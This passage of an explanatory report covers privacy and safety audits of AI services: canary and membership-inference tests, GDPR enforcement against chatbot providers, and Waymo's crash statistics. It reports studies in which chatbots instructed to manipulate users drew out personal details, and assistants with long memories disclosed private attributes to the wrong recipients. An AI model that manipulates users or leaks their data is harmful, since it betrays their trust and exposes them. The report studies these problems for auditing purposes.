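Patients with rare diseases are easier to identify than patients with common ones, so they benefit more from the noise that differential privacy adds, but they also have more to lose if a medical chatbot knows nothing about their disease. A privacy standard that requires a low ε could therefore cause a service to fail a nondiscrimination standard. To check, the provider would have to measure accuracy separately for each group, perhaps by estimating group membership, as Meta did with its users' race.

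### Testing a claim with planted records

An auditor cannot determine ε from a finished model, because ε describes an algorithm, but can look for evidence that the provider's figure is too low. One method is to write artificial records, called canaries, and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor tries to tell which canaries were included.

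A common way to guess is to calculate how much more probable the canary's text became during training. If the increase exceeds some cut-off, the auditor guesses that the canary was in the data. The hit rate is the share of planted canaries that the auditor recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of withheld canaries that the auditor wrongly says were planted. The definition of differential privacy limits how far apart these rates can be. Rearranging it, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does, gives a minimum for ε:

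ε ≥ ln[(hit rate − δ) / false-alarm rate]

A hit rate of 75 percent and a false-alarm rate of 25 percent give ln 3, or about 1.1, as in the coin-flip survey. If these rates were exact, a claim by the provider that ε was 0.5 would be false.

Real audits have to allow for luck. With 100 planted and 100 withheld canaries, the same rates would show with 95 percent confidence only that ε is above about 0.6. Even guessing all 200 correctly would show only that ε is above about 3.3, so an audit of this size could never disprove a claim that ε is 4, however badly the model leaked.

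The choice of canaries matters as much as their number. Mitchell and colleagues at Google trained a small Gemma model on emails from the energy company Enron, with clipping and so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically worthless. They tried several kinds of canaries, including random words, real emails, and templates filled with invented names and addresses. Only unusual emails written by an AI model revealed leakage above the 75-and-25-percent level, so an auditor using the older canaries would have found no serious leak.

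Audits are also least effective at testing the strongest privacy claims. In experiments with image models, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that improved canaries helped less consistently at an ε of 1, mainly because the noise hides the signal auditors look for.

### Guessing who was in the training data

Planting records requires the provider's cooperation. An outsider can instead take a real document and try to determine whether the model was trained on it, which researchers call membership inference. But a model may predict a document well simply because it is written in plain English, so strong tests compare the model with reference models that were not trained on that document.

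Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well an attack can identify documents in a model's training data (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*). They attacked models with up to a billion parameters and measured how often a document from the training data scored higher than one from outside it. Guessing would give 50 percent. The result stayed below 70 percent when the models were trained on each document once, as is common in large training runs. Training one small model on half as many documents, twice each, raised the result from 62 to 74 percent.

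Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled test on OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer has published its training data and methods. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the model's first phase of training with the chosen documents inserted. They then had an almost perfect reference that no real attacker would have, because the developer's own version was trained on the same data in the same order without those documents.

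Even so, a simple test recognised only 3.8 percent of documents that the model had seen once, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Better statistics improved the result considerably. The last column of the table applies the formula for ε to each result, with δ set to zero and no allowance for luck:

| Test on the same model | Documents recognised | Minimum ε implied |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score, one cut-off for all sources | 3.8% | 1.3 |
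| Refined score, one cut-off for all sources | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| Simple score, a cut-off for each source | 16.5% | 2.8 |
| Refined score, a cut-off for each source | 31.4% | 3.4 |

The developer trained OLMo 2 without differential privacy, so it has no privacy guarantee. But an auditor who ran only the first test might have thought it more private than VaultGemma, whose ε of 2.0 is an upper limit on privacy loss. Attacks without a reference model did little better than guessing.

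Repetition makes detection much easier. The test recognised most of the inserted scientific papers after between four and eight exposures. Combining documents also helps. With 13 matched pairs, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model learned from the collection. A blogger with dozens of posts in the training data is therefore easier to detect than any single post, which is another reason for a standard to protect people rather than sequences.

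A membership test can also succeed by detecting differences in topic and style rather than whether a document was in the training data. Many earlier studies compared documents from before a model's training cut-off with documents published later, and the two sets differ in these ways. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which simple programs without access to the model told the two sets apart better than the published attacks did.

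A failed attack doesn't show that a model is private, because a different attack might succeed. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a test identifies a document as training data and how easily an attacker can extract its text, so a good result on one test doesn't predict a good result on the other. Average results can also hide a few people whose data is badly exposed. Mitchell and colleagues call low leakage in an audit a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for considering a model private, and also recommend formal methods such as clipping and noise. Audits are still useful for models with a formal guarantee, because if the minimum privacy loss they measure is above the claimed ε, there is a mistake in the code or the proof. But most commercial chatbots have no such guarantee, and in Europe, whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on how well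 it resists attacks like these.

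## Chatbots under European data protection law

A chatbot can violate people's privacy even if its model has memorised nothing. The service stores what users type, may use it in later conversations, and can make false statements about people who have never used it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to all of this. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. OpenAI is the controller for ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a help bot on OpenAI's model is usually the controller for its customers' conversations.

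The GDPR contains few numbers, so much depends on how national regulators interpret it. They coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested, sets out how national regulators should judge AI models.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a provider gains a lot if its model qualifies as anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will either extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. It does not accept that a model qualifies merely because it consists of numbers rather than text. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including their cost, the available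 technology and who can access the model. A model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download. Some models cannot qualify, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings.

Under the EDPB's standard, the likelihood of extracting personal data must be "insignificant" for every person in the data. If an attacker could extract the records of one person in a million from a model trained on data about 10 million people, the average risk would be tiny, but ten people would be exposed. Neither the EDPB's "insignificant" nor HIPAA's "very small" has a numerical threshold.

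The provider has to prove its claim. The EDPB lists the evidence that regulators should look for:

- how the provider chose its sources, filtered out personal data and trained the model, including any use of differential privacy
- code reviews or audits showing that engineers built the model as planned
- tests against known attacks, with the results and a record of who ran them, when and how
- the provider's risk assessments, its data protection officer's advice, and what it told deployers about the remaining risks

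No single piece of evidence is conclusive, not even a passed attack test. If the documents do not convince a regulator that the safeguards work, the regulator can find that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, without first extracting anyone's data. In practice, providers must keep records showing that their safeguards work, but nobody has quantified how well they must work.

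If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, but it still applies to the conversations that the service collects. A deployer that uses another company's non-anonymous model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by finding out whether a court or regulator has ruled against it.

### The legitimate-interest test

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but a developer cannot realistically ask everyone whose name appears on the web. AI companies therefore often rely on "legitimate interest", which has three steps. Consider a provider that wants to train its next model on users' conversations:

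1. **Interest.** The provider must have a lawful aim that is precisely stated and not speculative. The EDPB accepts developing a chatbot to assist users as a possible example. "Future AI products" would probably be too vague.
2. **Necessity.** Using the conversations must serve that aim, and there must be no less intrusive way that works as well. If the provider could get the same result without personal data, it fails here. Otherwise it still has to justify the amount.
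3. **Balance.** The users' interests and rights must not outweigh the provider's interest. This depends on how private the data are, how many people they concern, whether some are children, what could happen to them, and what they could reasonably expect.

Mentioning a use of data in the privacy policy does not by itself mean that users expect it. The EDPB also distinguishes between a chatbot that adapts to one user and a provider that uses that person's messages to change the service for everyone. Someone who asks for tailored recipes presumably expects the first but perhaps not the second.

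If the balancing test goes against the provider, it can add safeguards, such as offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts or replacing real names with fake ones. Safeguards that the law already requires do not count. A provider that passes the test must still respect users' right to object.

EU law bans the processing of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless a separate exception applies; legitimate interest alone is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the ban covers an entire mixed dataset collected in bulk if it contains at least one sensitive item that the collector could not separate out. A large collection of chatbot conversations almost certainly contains many such items.

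The three steps make a provider answer the right questions in a sensible order, but they don't specify how much weight each answer should get, so two regulators could apply them to the same chatbot and reach different conclusions.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, made the best-known attempt to enforce these duties. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said at the time that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

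According to the judgment of the court that later heard the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), on 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then on 11 April suspended the ban and ordered several measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

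In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It accused the company of five violations:

- OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante.
- It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the information campaign ordered in 2023.

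OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its charges and more than eight months before the fine.

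The Garante argued that it kept its power over violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on those that continued afterward. The court replied that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company establishes itself before a final decision. Dividing cases by type of violation would require a judge to examine the violations before knowing which regulator had the power to punish them.

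The court did not rule on the other grounds of appeal and, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore neither clears OpenAI nor gives other providers a standard for a lawful chatbot. The page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now carries only a notice that the regulator has "temporarily" removed the decision. Regulators outside Ireland can still take provisional measures in an emergency, as the court noted, but normally only the Irish regulator could impose a lasting penalty on OpenAI.

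### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data, to have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, to have the data deleted. These rights suit databases, which store each fact about a person in a place where someone can look it up, change it or remove it. A chatbot service stores some data this way, such as account details and chat history, but the information in its model is spread across billions of numbers.

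When a registered user requests access to their data, the provider can search its systems by account and export the user's conversations, any stored "memories" and any labels it has attached to the user. It must normally reply within a month. For someone who has never used the service, the provider would have to search the training data by name, separate that person from namesakes and verify the requester's identity. Because the provider cannot export what the model has learned about a person, it can only prompt the model, and the answers may vary or be made up.

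**Correction.** A complaint filed in Austria in 2024 by the privacy group noyb shows how difficult it can be to correct personal data in a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person but this would also block correct information. Noyb also complained that OpenAI had not properly answered the person's request for access to their data.

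The second complaint, filed in Norway in 2025, concerned a false accusation of murder. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

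A provider can try to correct false output about a person with a filter, a web search that supplies the right facts, or further training. Each may change the answer to one question but not to a rephrased version, so testing a correction requires many questions. If 300 varied questions about Holmen produced no accusation of murder, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such accusations at about 1 percent for similar questions, with 95 percent confidence, which may still be too high for so serious a claim.

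The EDPB counts inaccurate, statistically inferred information as personal data, so a chatbot's sentence about someone can be personal data even if it is a prediction of likely words rather than a record about that person. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the warning does little for a man whose neighbours believe a false answer about him.

Erasing a conversation means finding every copy, including backups and copies held by contractors. Other laws can prevent or delay deletion. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the company had to keep saving new ones until September.

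Deleting information from a model is difficult. The sure method is to retrain the model without the data, which is very expensive for a large model. "Unlearning" tries to remove particular information by further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. The models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Compressing the models by storing each number less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83 percent. An auditor who tested only the uncompressed model would have greatly overestimated how much it had forgotten.

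According to the EDPB, if a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, depending on what is proportionate. Regulators can weigh technical and financial feasibility against the harm, so a person's chance of full erasure may depend on how much retraining costs.

### Leaked conversations and inferred traits

Chat logs can leak without an attack. In 2025 OpenAI let users make shared ChatGPT conversations visible to search engines, then withdrew the option after thousands of them appeared in Google results, some with intimate details. Users had to tick a box to allow this, but many probably did not understand what it did. *Forbes* found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button published them without a clear warning. A standard could limit how long providers keep logs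 and require them to test whether users understand sharing settings. Keeping logs for less time reduces what can leak, but providers also want them for investigating abuse and detecting users in danger.

Language models can also infer personal details that users never state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could guess traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. In one example, a remark about waiting at a "hook turn" pointed to Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane at some junctions.

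Later AI agents went beyond guessing people's traits to identifying them by name, as Lermen and colleagues did with Hacker News users for a few dollars each. Chatbots can also draw information out of users. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people, in which chatbots instructed to elicit personal details obtained significantly more than ordinary ones. A sympathetic, friendly approach worked best and also made users less likely to see a risk.

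A provider can hardly stop a model from making inferences about users, because the same ability lets it recognise that a user is a beginner or a child. A workable requirement would instead limit when the service can store those inferences, show them to advertisers or use them to set prices. An auditor could test compliance by creating accounts that hint at a pregnancy, for example, and then inspecting the stored profiles and the advertisements.

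### Contextual integrity

None of these tests would detect an assistant that shares accurate, lawfully stored information with the wrong person. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addresses this problem in her theory of contextual integrity. She defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. She describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality.

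When a patient tells a doctor about her depression, the norms of medicine allow the doctor to tell a specialist who is treating her, but not her landlord. An assistant with a long memory can make the same kind of inappropriate disclosure without being asked. For example, a user might mention her depression while asking about sleep, then a month later ask for an email requesting more time to pay the rent. The assistant might add the diagnosis to make the request more persuasive.

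*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, tested models for this kind of error. It gave each model memories of invented users, with more than 100 personal attributes per user, and set tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate. The worst model revealed up to 69 percent of the attributes it should have withheld. Models that revealed fewer of these attributes often did the tasks less well, since a model can avoid inappropriate disclosures by withholding every attribute, including the necessary ones.

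The violation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.1 percent over a single task and 9.6 percent over 40 tasks. It rose to 25.1 percent with five runs of each prompt, because the model leaked different attributes on different runs. A standard with a pass mark of 1 percent would therefore also need to specify the number of tasks and repetitions to be meaningful. Instructing models to respect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

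Checking information before sending it can reduce leaks. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues had a model identify each flow of information in a task and judge whether it was appropriate before acting. On an existing set of test cases, this reduced leakage by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 33 to 8 percent without making it less helpful.

An auditor can use the theory to identify what to examine, but somebody still has to decide which flows of information are appropriate. Few people would want their diagnosis sent to a landlord, but they may well disagree about sharing it with a sister, and norms differ between families and countries. A standard could start with the flows that nearly everyone rejects and leave the rest to the user, for instance by making the assistant ask before it sends something sensitive.

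### The dispute over what counts as personal data

All of these GDPR duties apply only to personal data, and the EU is debating how to define it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes in their chatbot conversations and sent the conversations to an AI developer, they would remain personal data for the hospital, which holds the key to the codes. They might not be personal data for the developer, in which case patients could not use the GDPR to demand that the developer give them access to the conversations or erase them.

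The Commission wants more legal certainty about such coded, or "pseudonymised", data, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) explains that supporters also say the change would align the text with a 2025 Court of Justice ruling, which accepted that coded data need not be personal for every recipient. In a joint letter, the Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), which represent companies in 11 member states, warned that dropping the new definition would undermine one of the package's main aims.

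The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, strongly oppose the change. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a press release on their joint opinion, they argue that the change goes beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the law's protection. They also reject a proposal to let the Commission decide when coded data stop being personal. They say a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

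On 21 October 2026 the member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, sided with the regulators and agreed to keep the present definition and add clearer rules on pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An earlier Council working paper proposed that the EDPB set the criteria for when pseudonymisation is good enough. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objects that the Council is giving more power to the regulators whose broad readings of the law made reform necessary.

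The AI provisions in the Council's text may change more for chatbots. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the text would allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. The text would also add an article on legitimate interest. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that this article would make companies' interests prevail automatically whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI", which would largely remove the balancing step. The article refers to the right to object, which noyb says applies anyway. The EDPB and EDPS consider a special provision unnecessary because AI companies can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases.

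None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only when Parliament has agreed its own position. *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reports that a draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations. In November, a coalition that includes the French human-rights league LDH urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, LDH, 2026).

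The Commission's definition is basically sensible, because a company that cannot identify the people in its data poses less of a threat to them. But what a company can reasonably do changes with its tools, and AI agents can now identify some anonymous writers cheaply. A developer holding coded conversations will therefore find it hard to argue that it has no reasonable means of identifying the people in them.

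## Robotaxis: judging safety by crashes per mile

Robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) come closer than any other AI service to having a safety record that outsiders can measure. Outsiders can count crashes, divide by the miles driven, and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on the same streets. US robotaxi companies must also report their crashes to the government, whereas there is no comparable incident data for chatbots.

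Measuring crashes per mile matters because a growing fleet can have more crashes even while it drives more safely. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tripled in Los Angeles as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

### Compulsory crash reports

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered certain companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the present version, in force since June 2025, a robotaxi company has five days to report a crash that:

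- killed someone or sent someone to hospital
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user
- set off an airbag
- left a vehicle needing a tow

Other crashes with property damage go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The previous version covered every crash, however minor, and gave companies one day to report the most serious ones. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a request to extend the reporting duty for three years, explains that companies had to keep staff available on weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days.

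NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the crash reports alone do not give a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or nothing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every reporting company with the mix for human drivers. But a company that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method cannot show which companies are safe.

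### The rule of three

Even with the mileage, a clean record means little until the fleet has driven far enough. Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the rule of three.

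In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far robotaxis would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The death rate on US roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Robotaxis would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

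The required distance depends on the baseline. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the distance to 224 million miles. The calculation also assumes no deaths. After one death, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to meet RAND's baseline.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage still too low for a statistically significant result. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner.

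### Waymo's crash record

The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes that robotaxi companies had reported for July 2021 to December 2024, and kept the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver, in 50 million miles of driving.

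The human baseline is the number of police-reported crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin divided by federal estimates of the miles driven there. It leaves out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. In the table, a rate ratio of 0.32 means Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than the baseline.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
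|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit from the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Chance cannot explain the overall difference, because the whole interval is well below 1. The three crashes with cyclists are too few to support any conclusion, since the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. The companies reported no fatal crashes in the period, but this is also weak evidence. At the human rate on these streets, Waymo would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time by chance.

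Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover more than five times the distance. The company publishes the reductions below, and the approximate counts are derived from its figures. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the human baseline as exact.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
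| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Any injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same method in an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They also found a 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at junctions, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

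Results for a single city can rest on too few miles to show that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also had no such crash, the upper bound after 67 million miles is 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

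### Disputes over the baseline

Human drivers often under-report minor crashes that Waymo must report. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by judging each crash themselves, but they acknowledge that their judgements were subjective and that many crash descriptions lacked detail.

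**Road mix.** Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. IIHS used whole urban areas, so its San Francisco baseline includes Oakland, where Waymo's cars did not operate. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27. Compared with the lower figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of 47 percent rather than 90 percent. The 47 percent figure probably understates the benefit, because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that people might not report to the police.

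Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not the car has passengers, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

**The average driver.** The human baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA objects to this low standard in the headline *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a robotaxi "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*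 (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25.3 million miles.

Crash rates cannot quickly show whether a software update is safe. Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, so the average could look good even if a new version were more dangerous. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If a new version had run for four weeks at that pace without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would still have been 0.38 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21.

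### What Cruise left out

Crash statistics also depend on honest reports. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

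The omission would have made little difference to Cruise's crash rate, because the event counts as one serious-injury crash with or without the dragging. But it hid the most important fault, that the car started moving again with a person underneath it. NHTSA needs descriptions of crashes as well as counts to find such faults. The public sees less, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions confidential. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions and blacked out some completely.

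### Waymo and the school buses

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release dated August 20. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses, and after the change the software in some cars wrongly classified them as blocking the bus and moved them.

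Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and announced a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault had no effect on its crash rate. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem.

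The violations continued after the recall, and software was not the only cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, records that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

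In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

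Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps estimate the danger, but the law does not excuse a driver because others do the same. A safety standard for robotaxis therefore needs some fixed rules as well as a maximum crash rate, and it has to cover situations too rare to affect that rate. In 2026 Waymo issued recalls because its cars might not stop for flooded lanes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and because they could drive into closed construction zones (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

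### The safety case

A company that wants to launch a robotaxi has no crash record to rely on. It can instead write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles and other products first published in 2020, requires one. The part of a safety case about school buses might look like this:

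- **Claim:** The car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its signals.
- **Argument:** The cameras detect the signals, the software puts them ahead of keeping traffic moving, and a remote assistant answers correctly when the software is unsure.
- **Evidence:** Results from simulations and test tracks, the assistants' error rate, and recordings of school buses that the cars have met on the road.

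This claim would support the broader claim that the service poses no unreasonable risk. UL 4600 lists hazards and common mistakes for the company to consider, and it requires an independent assessor to look for gaps in the argument. For the school buses, an assessor could ask whether the company had repeated its tests on the August release, or how well remote assistants could see the bus's lights. The company must also collect data once the cars are in use and revise the safety case if an assumption is wrong.

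Under UL 4600, a company chooses its own safety criteria and has to justify them. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. A safety case can therefore cover new software and rare dangers, for which no crash statistics exist. But two competent assessors may disagree about whether an argument is good enough, and a company can write a persuasive case for an unsafe car. With a pass mark, such as a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles, assessors who use the same data and baseline should reach the same verdict, and the public can compare companies.

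Waymo uses a safety case before it releases a new version, then uses crash data to check whether its process works. It says the crash data are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Waymo decides that itself, under its own approval guidelines.

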